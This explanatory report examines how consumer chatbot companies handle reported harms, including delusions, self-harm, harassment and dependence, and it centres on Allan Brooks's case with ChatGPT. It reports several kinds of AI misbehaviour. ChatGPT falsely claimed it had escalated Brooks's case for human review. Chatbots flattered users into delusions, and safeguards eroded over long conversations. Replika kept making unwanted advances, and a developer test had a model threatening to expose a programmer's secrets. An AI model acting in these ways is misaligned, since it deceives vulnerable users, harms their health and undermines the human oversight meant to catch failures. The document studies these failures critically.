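# How consumer chatbot companies have handled harms reported by their own users

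## What counts as a chatbot harm, and what does handling one involve?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most consumer chatbots now run on a large language model, a system that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and composes each reply by predicting which words are likely to come next. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission. They use them mostly to look things up or get work done, but some people also confide in them. A number of these users, or their families, have reported serious harm that they connect with the product: delusions, self-harm, sexual harassment, dependence, and deaths. The companies hold the conversations and control the product, so much depends on how they respond to these reports.

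### Three kinds of product

Companion chatbots are sold or used as friends, partners or fictional characters. Character.AI and Replika are the best-known examples. Replika's website introduces it as a companion "who cares" and is "Always on your side", according to *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen. Mental-health chatbots, such as Woebot and Wysa, offer emotional support or therapy. Some follow prewritten rules, while newer ones use a language model. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, answer questions and help with almost any task that involves text.

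These labels describe how companies sell the products better than how people use them, and any of the products can be involved in a harm. JCOTS cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people who turn to AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. JCOTS concludes that lawmakers gain nothing by treating companion chatbots as a separate class. That seems to go a little too far, because the products do not all offer the same protection. JCOTS also describes a test in which researchers posed as adolescents in a crisis to 25 chatbots. The general-purpose chatbots replied appropriately more than 80% of the time, and the companion chatbots did so 22.2% of the time.

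Convenience is much of the reason people take personal crises to programs built for tasks like drafting emails. The health research organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 American adults and found that 16% had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health, rising to 28% of those under 30. Among people who had asked AI about their health in general, 65% said wanting a quick answer was a major reason, and 36% felt more comfortable looking such things up in private. About one in five could not afford to see a provider, and nearly as many had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. In a Gallup poll reported by PBS, others said that a provider had dismissed them or that they were too embarrassed to talk to a person.

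Some people also become intimate with a chatbot without deliberately choosing to. JCOTS describes a six-month study whose participants often began with practical tasks and drifted into more intimate conversations. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that only 10% of American adults say they use chatbots for emotional support, and 4% for companionship, but people who drift into such conversations may not think of them as either.

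### What users report

A user report is a message from a user, a relative or a clinician telling a company or an authority that a chatbot caused harm. The sender does not have to prove the claim and may be wrong about the cause.

Who sends the report affects what is in it. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. The affected users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Loss of insight, meaning that a person no longer recognises a symptom as a symptom, was 37.9 percentage points more common in the accounts by other people. This is roughly what one would expect, because people do not usually report a delusion while they are having it. Relatives may also write mainly about the worst cases. Either way, a company that takes complaints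 only from the account holder is likely to miss some of the most serious cases. Clinicians can add a diagnosis and a medical history, but only for patients who come to them, and in KFF's poll only 42% of those who had used AI for mental health went on to see a professional.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) sorts the harms found in 119 papers into five groups. Psychiatric, relational and cognitive harms happen to people, while the other two groups, unsafe outputs and weak privacy or regulation, are conditions that make harm possible. The distinction between harm and output matters because a dangerous reply hurts no one if nobody acts on it, and a long run of replies can harm someone even if each one would pass inspection.

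Five kinds of harm come up repeatedly. In cases of self-harm and suicide, a chatbot may have supplied a method, encouraged an intention, or continued the conversation without pointing the user to help. Chatbot-associated delusions are fixed false beliefs that arise or grow during long use. The press calls them "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), most cases start with innocuous everyday use and build gradually. Morrin and colleagues' raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts, and in 47 of these the user believed that the AI was conscious. Signs of dependence include compulsive use, withdrawal from other people, and sometimes grief when an update changes a companion's personality.

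The remaining harms are sexual content sent to minors and dangerous health advice. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) lists examples of such advice from earlier studies and press reports: incorrect doses, overlooked contraindications, and calorie restriction for people recovering from eating disorders. An investigator may need only one message to establish a wrong dose or sexual content in a child's account, but would need more to establish delusions or dependence.

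### Why the cause is hard to trace

When an ordinary program crashes, an engineer repeats the user's steps, sees the same crash and looks for the code responsible. Little of this works for a chatbot, which picks its words partly by chance. The same question can get a harmless reply today and a harmful one tomorrow, and two users with the same problem may get different answers. Even a developer who reproduces the reply often cannot explain why the model produced it, as JCOTS notes.

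Companies also keep changing the product by replacing models, adjusting their tone and adding features such as memory, often without the user noticing. The people in Morrin and colleagues' sample had used a chatbot for a median of 12 months, which is long enough to have talked to several versions under one name. An investigator who tests the current version may be testing one the user never used.

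Another difficulty is that harm can build up over a very large number of messages. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. The logs held 391,562 messages, about 20,600 per person, which was too many for the researchers to label by hand.

For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages from an imaginary user who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and who gradually moves from odd experiences to psychotic ideas. They sent the messages, one per day, to 15 models, and four trained psychology students rated every reply. Three models described the situation as a possible mental-health problem within six days, and two more did so within a fortnight. Six took until day 21 or later, and the remaining four never did.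 Two of the models that came to treat the situation consistently as clinical still never suggested a break from the chatbot. The script was fixed and each model went through it only once, so the experiment measures what the models wrote but not whether a real person would have got worse.

Outsiders have difficulty seeing the evidence because the conversations are private, stored in the user's account and on the company's servers. Outside researchers depend on donated logs. Moore and colleagues advertised for volunteers and also obtained logs through the Human Line Project. Families often find a transcript only after a crisis, if they find one at all. The company can read the text, but Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that nobody can reliably judge a person's mental state from a transcript. Two users may write much the same thing in very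 different states of mind, and lost sleep or a broken friendship may never appear in the chat.

### Sycophancy and the weakening of safeguards

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, may partly explain these slow harms. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes several ways of measuring it. Some researchers count how often a model accepts a false statement, while others count how often it sides with the user in a personal quarrel or fails to question the user's framing of a problem. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

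The usual explanation for chatbots' tendency to agree with users is a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rated highly. Since people tend to like agreement, the model becomes more agreeable. This training cannot be the only cause, because, as Public Citizen notes, researchers have also seen the tendency in models that had not yet gone through it.

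Flattery is awkward to remove because users like it. In the experiments behind *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model more and were more likely to return to it, but it left them less willing to repair a conflict with another person. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports a link between sycophancy and empathy, and warns that making a chatbot more empathetic will not solve the problem. Constant agreement may be dangerous for someone who is developing a delusion. Moore and colleagues found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbot messages in their logs, but all 19 users had reported harm, so the figure does not show how much flattery other users encounter.

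A second problem is that a model's safeguards, the behaviours that should make it refuse a dangerous request or point to a crisis line, can weaken over long conversations. Developers mostly train and test these safeguards on single messages, but the model composes each reply from the conversation so far. Salmani and Lewis had a simulated user press three models for harmful material, and the share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first turn to 15–44% by turn 101. Few distressed people behave like that simulated user, but one large developer has described the same weakening in its own product. In a post that Public Citizen quotes, it explained that the chatbot might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages over a long period. Models can also cross other limits. *The Slow Drift of Support*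 (2026) tested conversations of up to 20 rounds for replies that guaranteed safety, took over a professional's role or hinted at an exclusive relationship.

### How a classifier works

No company could employ enough people to read every conversation, and few users would want it to. Companies therefore rely on classifiers, programs that label messages automatically, for example as showing suicidal intent. A classifier typically scores each message and flags it if the score passes a cut-off. Moore and colleagues used a language model to score messages from 0 to 10, with a cut-off of 7 for most labels and 9 for the most serious. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more real cases, and no setting avoids both errors.

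In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used a second AI system to search 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot, and had clinicians check conversations that the chatbot's own classifier had not flagged. Four of the six authors work for the chatbot's maker, which is a reason for some caution. The clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that the classifier had missed, though the chatbot had still given crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had worked out a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and degrees of risk, and later messages in that code did not trigger the classifier.

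Crisis conversations are also rare, so even a filter with a low error rate can raise many false alarms. When clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations, they found suicidal or self-harm content in six. The second AI system had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations. Its error rate was under 1%, but nearly half of its flags were wrong. If such conversations made up one in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the same error rate would produce about eight false alarms for every real case. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) likewise projects how the precision of three other crisis filters depends on prevalence.

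### The four tasks

To handle these harms properly, a company has to detect and assess them, change the product and disclose what it found. Drug makers have long had to do much the same, a practice called pharmacovigilance.

Detection means finding out that something has gone wrong, whether from a user report, a classifier, a clinician or a journalist. Each of these sources misses some harms. For example, people who no longer recognize that they are unwell do not complain, and classifiers miss harm when the conversation contains no alarming words.

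Assessing a harm means deciding how serious it is, how likely it is that the chatbot contributed, and whether other users are affected. That requires the transcript, the model version, the dates and some information about the person's health beforehand, so a short complaint is rarely enough. In Morrin and colleagues' study, pairs of raters with clinical experience agreed only about 71% of the time on whether delusions were present in the accounts they read. The company must also know how many people used the product, because 50 reports from 10,000 users is a far higher rate than 50 from 500 million.

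Changing the product may mean retraining the model, moving a classifier's cut-off, limiting the length of sessions or keeping minors out. Any of these can backfire. Abruptly refusing to talk when a user mentions suicide could do harm, even though it seems safe. Morrin and colleagues point out in their viewpoint that patients whose psychotherapy ends prematurely tend to do worse, and that a dropped call to a crisis line can interrupt someone who was calming down. So the company needs to check afterwards whether the change helped, in long conversations as well as short ones.

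Disclosure is the task outsiders depend on most. JCOTS complains that incident reporting and independent, verifiable safety testing are lacking, and says that companies closely guard their data. Users and families need to know what happened in their own case. Regulators and researchers need to know how many reports there were, how the company counted them, and what it changed and when. Without the date and the model version, a psychiatrist cannot tell whether a patient fell ill before or after the change.

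## What harms have been documented, and how strong is the evidence?

Most of what researchers and journalists have published so far consists of collected cases, which show the kinds of harm much more clearly than how often they happen or whether chatbots caused them. One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm happens. Estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how many people used the product, and showing that the chatbot caused it requires some idea of how the same people would have fared without it.

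### Cases collected from news reports

*Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) was an early attempt to collect cases of harm from chatbots. Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry, and Ramos, a student, searched the press, technology news sites and scholarly databases between November 2024 and July 2025 for phrases such as "AI therapy incidents". Their article lists 30 products, but the harms it describes involve only three of them by name (ChatGPT, Character.AI and Replika), plus a few chatbots not on the list, such as Grok. The list therefore makes the problem look broader than the cases do. Frances and Ramos call the collection "necessarily anecdotal".

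The collection also mixes people who came to harm with researchers who were testing a chatbot, and it is not always clear which is which. The table sorts the main entries.

| Entry in the review | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Several chatbots urged a desperate 14-year-old boy to kill himself | Test: a psychiatrist played the boy with 10 chatbots |
| A chatbot listed nearby bridges for someone with suicidal thoughts | Test by a Stanford researcher |
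| Claude threatened to reveal a programmer's secrets | Test by its developer, Anthropic |
| A chatbot encouraged a plan to kill the Queen | Labelled a test, but the BBC report behind it concerns a real man |
| A chatbot wrote "please die" to a college student | Real user, from a news report |
| ChatGPT persuaded a woman with severe mental illness that she should stop her medication | Real user, from a news report |
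| A man who believed that his chatbot companion had been "killed" attacked his mother, and police shot him | Real user, from a news report |
| A Florida teenager killed himself after an intense relationship with a Character.AI chatbot | Real user; his mother's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot was responsible |
| Character.AI exposed an 11-year-old girl to sexual content | Allegation in a lawsuit |
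| Replika made unwanted sexual advances | Real users, from app-store reviews |
| Character.AI characters promoted self-harm and anorexia | Material on the site, with no particular injured user |

Tests don't harm anyone, and the bridges entry is the most misleading about this because it presents a test as a real user's experience. Frances and Ramos describe "someone who had just expressed suicidal thoughts", but according to The Independent, a researcher told ChatGPT about losing a job and then asked for the tallest bridges in New York. The entry about the Queen makes the opposite mistake and describes a real man's case as a test. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), the shorter print version, labelled "commentary", omits the Queen entry and leaves the bridges entry unchanged.

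A count by the New York Times is more consistent, since it covers real people and a single product. Its reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, according to an extract in Information for Practice's *‘ChatGPT Psychosis’* (2025). The count doesn't establish whether ChatGPT caused the crises, or how common they are. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), so 50 cases would be one user in 14 million, but that figure mostly reflects how many cases the reporters could find.

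In January 2026 the same newspaper reported what more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists had told it about their patients' chatbot use. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) describes their experiences as overwhelmingly negative, with some positive ones. Clinicians can recognise illness better than reporters can, but clinicians with bad experiences were presumably more likely to get in touch.

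*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a 2026 academic synthesis, numbers its sources as cases, but its "Case 21" is an expert letter and its "Case 22" is a review of other literature. The highest case number is therefore not a count of patients.

### Complaints from Replika users

The evidence on sexual harassment is more systematic because Replika's users left a large public record. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, collected 154,315 English-language reviews of the app from the Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped 51,730 very short or very long reviews and used a program that rates the tone of a text to pick out 35,105 negative ones from the rest. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment. The researchers read all 1,040 and rejected 240, leaving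 800. The true number of complaints in the store is probably higher, because the length limit removed some of the most detailed accounts and, apart from a trial sample of 500, the researchers did not check the reviews the model passed over.

In 177 of the 800 reviews, users described advances that continued after they had objected. Another 106 complained that the chatbot sent unwanted sexual pictures or asked users for photos of their own. In 85, a safety feature had failed. For example, one user had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent flirting, but Replika flirted anyway. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors. Nearly 40% of the complaints were too vague to classify further, a common weakness of accounts that weren't written for an investigation.

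Harassment complaints never made up more than about 3% of Replika's reviews in any month. The share of users who were harassed could be higher or lower, since most users never write a review and those who do may be unusually pleased or angry. The timing of the complaints is more informative. They rose when Replika's avatars began sending selfies in September 2022 and peaked that December, when the company extended erotic selfies to male avatars. They fell sharply after Italy's data protection authority intervened and the company restricted sexual features. News coverage does not explain the peak, which came just before the press took up the subject. This is some of the better causal evidence on any chatbot harm. Causation is also easier to establish here than for a delusion or a suicide, because the unwanted message is itself most of the harm.

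Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, studied conversations instead of complaints. They found harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 29.3% of 35,390 excerpts, mostly from screenshots, that 10,149 users had posted to Replika's main Reddit forum up to March 2023. This share may not reflect how often Replika behaves harmfully overall, because people post the exchanges that strike them as funny, touching or disturbing. Some users had set out to provoke the chatbot, and a popular challenge on the forum was to hand Replika a virtual weapon and see what it did. The definition of harm is also very wide. It covers a mistaken reply that the French Open was a golf tournament as well as 304 instances in which Replika encouraged, normalised or worsened self-harm.

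The labelling may also have inflated the figure. When the researchers coded 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts, they found harmful behaviour in 454, or 22.7%. The share rose to 29.3% after a language model coded the other 33,390. The study is most useful as a catalogue, because it includes behaviours that a list of medical harms would leave out, such as Replika changing the subject when a user mentioned that their daughter was being bullied.

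### Searches of psychiatric records

One advantage of patient records is that they include people who did not volunteer to be studied. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients whom the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region treated between September 2022 and June 2025. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that they searched more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

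Chatbot use was judged to have possibly harmed 38 patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 of them. In six, the chatbot appeared to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about methods of self-injury. Five had used it to count calories obsessively, which aggravated an eating disorder. A few others had worsening mania, or had used the chatbot compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts.

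Thirty-eight patients in 54,000 is about one in 1,400, but this is not the risk to a psychiatric patient who uses a chatbot, because nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used one. Clinicians in the region do not routinely ask, so the notes cover only patients who brought it up themselves, and the search terms would have missed most other products by name. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. He may well be right, but the study cannot show how many more cases there are. Notes describing possible harm became more frequent over the period, and he attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. He had also proposed in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions, so he was looking for an effect he already expected. The researchers do not claim to have proved a causal link.

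The study's entry in a public database of AI incidents omits some of this caution. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) mentions the 54,000 patients but not the 38. The accompanying explanation includes the claim that chatbot use has "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides", which goes well beyond the study's findings.

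### What incident databases count

The two best-known databases of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD monitor takes clusters of news articles from a commercial service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. For the AI Incident Database, volunteers submit reports and human editors decide what qualifies. Its definition covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. Both databases cover all kinds of AI, including self-driving cars and facial recognition.

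Mengesha and colleagues tried to use the two databases to learn whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous for people who talk to them about suicide or self-harm. They asked how many such conversations in the United States each year involved a chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the number of harms those entries represented rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each covered many people or chatbots. One of them relied on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. A single entry in the AI Incident Database can cover a very large group, as *Incident 1253* does with hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week. Three of the twelve entries for 2025 were safety tests in which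 nobody was at risk.

By contrast, the OECD monitor overcounted. Its eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 included many duplicates and general articles about the dangers of chatbots. After the researchers removed these, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The count for 2025 could therefore be three, twelve, 77 or 110,025, depending on what one counts.

Even with better editing, these counts could not show how many harms occur each year. A harm enters a news-based database only if it comes to light, someone connects it with a chatbot, a record survives, and a journalist hears of it and publishes. Most private conversations about suicide never come to light. Sudden, dramatic events involving English speakers are much more likely to be recorded than slow harms such as dependence. Articles may also appear months or years after the event, and because the OECD monitor groups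 articles over only four days, later coverage can look like a new incident. Even without these problems, a rising count could mean that chatbots had become more dangerous, that more people were using them, or that journalists had become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues therefore treat the databases as giving a lower bound on harm.

One estimate combines usage data with figures from OpenAI, including the company's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It assumes that other chatbots resemble ChatGPT. By this estimate, about 4 million relevant conversations took place in the United States in 2024, and the chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of them. In 2025 there were about 12 million such conversations, with bad responses in about 4 million. The number of bad responses rose, but their share fell from about 60% to 33%.

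The direction is plausible, but the totals deserve little confidence. OpenAI measured bad responses in conversations it described as "challenging", so applying the same percentages to every conversation about suicide probably overestimates the number of bad responses. A bad response also does not necessarily injure the user. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. When they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, their model gave only a 58.6% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling.

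### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in crisis for unrelated reasons. If, for illustration, one person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode each year whatever technology they use, that would be 70,000 people among 700 million users. Many of them would have talked to the chatbot in the weeks before, quite possibly about the beliefs they were developing. Fifty cases in a newspaper are no evidence that episodes are more common than they would be without chatbots. A counsellor made a similar point to The Philadelphia Inquirer: "One or two or five cases isn't enough to make a direct correlation."

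The illness may also lead to the chatbot use. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, and a chatbot is available at night when friends are not. *An Echo Chamber of One* raises the possibility that in some cases the chatbot is part of the delusion's content rather than its cause, much as radios or machines were for earlier patients. Some case reports describe something in between. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the chatbot backed up a patient's delusions, but the clinicians saw it as one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment, not as the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that current evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

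Background rates are a good reason not to read much into the size of a case count, but chatbots could still be harmful. If they raised the number of first episodes in the example above by 10%, 7,000 more people would fall ill each year, and no collection of cases could distinguish them from the 70,000 who would have fallen ill anyway.

Transcripts help somewhat, because they show what the chatbot said. In the 19 users' logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 69 messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message, although this may only mean that the most attached users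 both wrote such messages and kept talking. The researchers left out logs that showed no delusions, so the study has no comparison with heavy users who stayed well.

*DelusionEval* (2026) addresses another objection, that only older models behave this way. It tested how current chatbots would respond in 677 conversation histories taken from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals. The newer models still showed the behaviours that Moore and colleagues had identified. The study doesn't show how many people the newer models have harmed.

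To determine cause, researchers would need to follow users and comparable non-users over time, or vary a chatbot's behaviour under controlled conditions and measure changes in symptoms. Østergaard has called for experiments of the second kind. Very little such work exists on delusions. Diel and colleagues found only seven papers that deal mainly with delusions among the 119 they reviewed, and describe that literature as heavily conceptual.

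### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots also help some people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. Their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. Random assignment makes this stronger causal evidence than any available on delusions. But the people on the waiting list were given no treatment, so the trial does not show that a chatbot works as well as a therapist or a good self-help book.

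*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* reports that evaluations of Woebot and Wysa also suggest some improvement in depression and anxiety, but calls the evidence preliminary and notes that it comes largely from feasibility and observational studies. The literature is now large enough to include reviews of reviews, such as *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*. Østergaard remains unimpressed by the trials so far.

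Outside trials, reports of help come from much the same sources as reports of harm. In the Danish records, 32 patients had used a chatbot in seemingly constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and another 20 had used one to organise practical tasks. Of the Replika reviews that Namvarpour and colleagues kept after their length filter, about two-thirds were not negative. These reports have the same weaknesses as the complaints. A user who feels better may have been recovering anyway, and one who enjoys a companion's constant agreement may not notice that it is doing harm.

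The benefits and harms also come largely from different kinds of use. Diel and colleagues point out that studies of chatbots as treatment typically involve clinical oversight, safeguards or a product made for mental health, while many of the severe harms have come from people using general-purpose chatbots on their own. Good results from a supervised therapy chatbot are therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT is safe for someone who confides in it without supervision.

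## What happens when a user reports a harm to the company?

A chatbot company may never hear of a harm unless the user, or someone close to them, works out how to report it. Someone who confides in a chatbot at home has no equivalent of the staff in a clinical trial, whom patients can tell if the treatment seems to be making things worse.

### Ways to report a harm

Users can usually rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, fill in a report form in the app, or write to the help centre or the company's executives.

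A thumbs-down takes a second to give, but it doesn't show whether the reply was dull, wrong or dangerous. It also applies to a single reply, so it is poorly suited to reporting a harm that built up over thousands of messages. People who are developing a delusion may well press thumbs-up. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, a lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the company has acknowledged that it trained an April 2025 update to ChatGPT partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that this weakened the part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check.

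A report form inside the app can be much more useful, because the company can attach the conversation, the date and the model version automatically. But the form, like the rating button, is inside the user's account, so a parent or doctor would need the user's phone or password to reach it. They can write to the help centre instead, but they have to identify the account and describe conversations they may never have seen. If the user is an adult, the company may also have privacy reasons for not discussing the account with them.

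Character.AI's help centre has a page for users whose character has started to talk like a real person at a keyboard, and who want to know whether people are watching their chats. Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the page's explanation that characters are "good at pretending to be real". This presumably answers the question for most readers, but someone who has become convinced that the character is a person needs more help, and a standard answer doesn't let the company find out which users are in that position.

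### Allan Brooks's attempts to tell OpenAI

Allan Brooks made the best-documented attempt to report a harm. He founded a recruiting business in Ontario, Canada, and later sued OpenAI. His lawyers wrote the complaint, so its claims about his state of mind and what caused it are allegations. But the complaint also reproduces some of ChatGPT's messages, and outsiders have read the rest of the transcript.

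Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023 for tasks like work emails and recipes, and he says he had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he asked it to explain the number pi. As the conversation moved on to number theory and physics, ChatGPT praised his ideas and named the resulting theory "chronoarithmics". It then told him the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private communications. He spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, about 14 hours a day. According to the complaint, he neglected his work, withdrew from his family and forgot to eat.

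Brooks had doubts throughout. He alleges that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and that it reassured him every time. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied "Not even remotely crazy". On May 19 he told it that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. ChatGPT argued at length that he was not delusional and offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother. His brother had noticed the problem while it was happening, but he raised it with Brooks, who then took it to the chatbot.

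During these weeks Brooks sent warnings about the supposed danger to encryption, not about ChatGPT, to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies. ChatGPT helped him write them and suggested that he call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn so that the recipients would take him more seriously. When nobody answered, ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him. He finally described the discoveries to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at close to zero.

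Brooks then confronted ChatGPT, which at first defended the story but later conceded that it had reinforced a false narrative. When he asked it to alert OpenAI, it replied that it would escalate the conversation "internally right now". In another exchange, it said that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had triggered a second one manually. When he asked for proof, it said the session was now "marked for human review as a high-severity incident" and listed categories that included psychological harm.

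None of this was true. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the conversations and knew ChatGPT could not do such things when he worked there. But ChatGPT's assurances were so convincing that he asked the company whether it had since gained the ability (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

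ChatGPT most likely promised to escalate because a language model writes text that suits the conversation, and a good support agent would make that promise to an upset customer. The promise is still worse than a refusal, because anyone who believes it has less reason to write to the company. Brooks wrote anyway, but others in his position may not have, and OpenAI would have no report from them. It would have been much better for ChatGPT to tell him that it could not file reports and to give him the support team's address.

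In the complaint, Brooks's lawyers draw a different conclusion from these exchanges. They argue that OpenAI was aware of what he was going through because ChatGPT had listed it, including skipped meals and calls to security agencies. That argument seems weak, because the model could produce the list from the conversation itself without any employee having seen it. OpenAI had the information on its servers, but storing a message is very different from knowing its contents, and a working reporting system is one of the few ways the company would learn them.

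### The replies from support

Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He described a severe psychological impact, offered the full transcripts, and said other people might not be as lucky as he was. His lawyers say he got only automated responses until he had sent several emails. The person who eventually answered acknowledged that the situation was serious and wrote that it "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement".

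By Adler's account, as Nolan reports it, Brooks sent OpenAI's support staff detailed descriptions of the harm and excerpts from the conversations. Most of the replies were generic or irrelevant, including advice on personalisation settings. Support did not address the delusions or pass the case to OpenAI's Trust and Safety team, which handles dangerous uses of the product.

The two accounts are compatible, since the customer could have received one sympathetic reply and several useless ones. They also suggest that the problem was not a lack of sympathy. The agent had conceded a serious failure in writing, and the customer was offering the evidence. A company with a procedure for such cases would have opened an investigation after that reply. Neither account mentions anyone at OpenAI accepting his offer of the transcripts.

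Brooks's report was unusually good. He had recovered enough to describe what had happened, he had a complete written record with dates, and he was persistent. A report from someone who is still unwell, or from a relative who has seen only a few screenshots, would be much harder to assess. If support could not handle Brooks's case, it probably did no better with those.

This is only one case, and other users may have had better treatment. Both descriptions of the emails come from Brooks's side or from Adler, a critic of OpenAI who had left the company with a public warning that AI developers were racing ahead without robust safety methods. But OpenAI confirmed his most surprising finding.

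### What Adler recommended

Adler contacted Brooks and obtained the full transcript, which is longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. He then ran some of OpenAI's safety classifiers on it. In one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, the classifiers flagged 83% of them for excessive validation, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for telling Brooks that he was special.

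Adler notes that the rates varied between conversations. These figures, like the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, include no comparison with ordinary users. If ChatGPT was flattering nearly everyone that spring, the classifiers would have been little use for identifying a user in trouble.

That objection is much weaker once someone has complained. Support then has a name and an account, and only has to check whether this customer's conversations look as bad as he says. Support could have used the classifiers to check Brooks's conversations quickly. Adler complained that the tools existed but their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", and support seems to have been just as disconnected.

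Brooks's lawyers go further and argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations outright, since ChatGPT already refuses requests for song lyrics and other copyrighted text. The comparison is not very convincing, because a request for the text of a named book is easier to recognise than a delusion. A man enthusiastically discussing number theory may be deluded, but he may also be a mathematician or be writing a novel.

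Adler's three main recommendations were to staff the support teams adequately, use the safety tools properly, and nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones. New sessions would help because safeguards weaken in long conversations. But a new chat may still retain some of what came before, because ChatGPT's memory feature carries details from one conversation into the next. Brooks alleges that OpenAI turned this feature on by default.

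The first recommendation is the least technical and probably the cheapest. Adler told Nolan that people know AI makes mistakes but hope humans are watching and will catch the worst cases. He thought those human safety nets did not work as intended here. "I'm really concerned by how OpenAI handled support here," he told TechCrunch.

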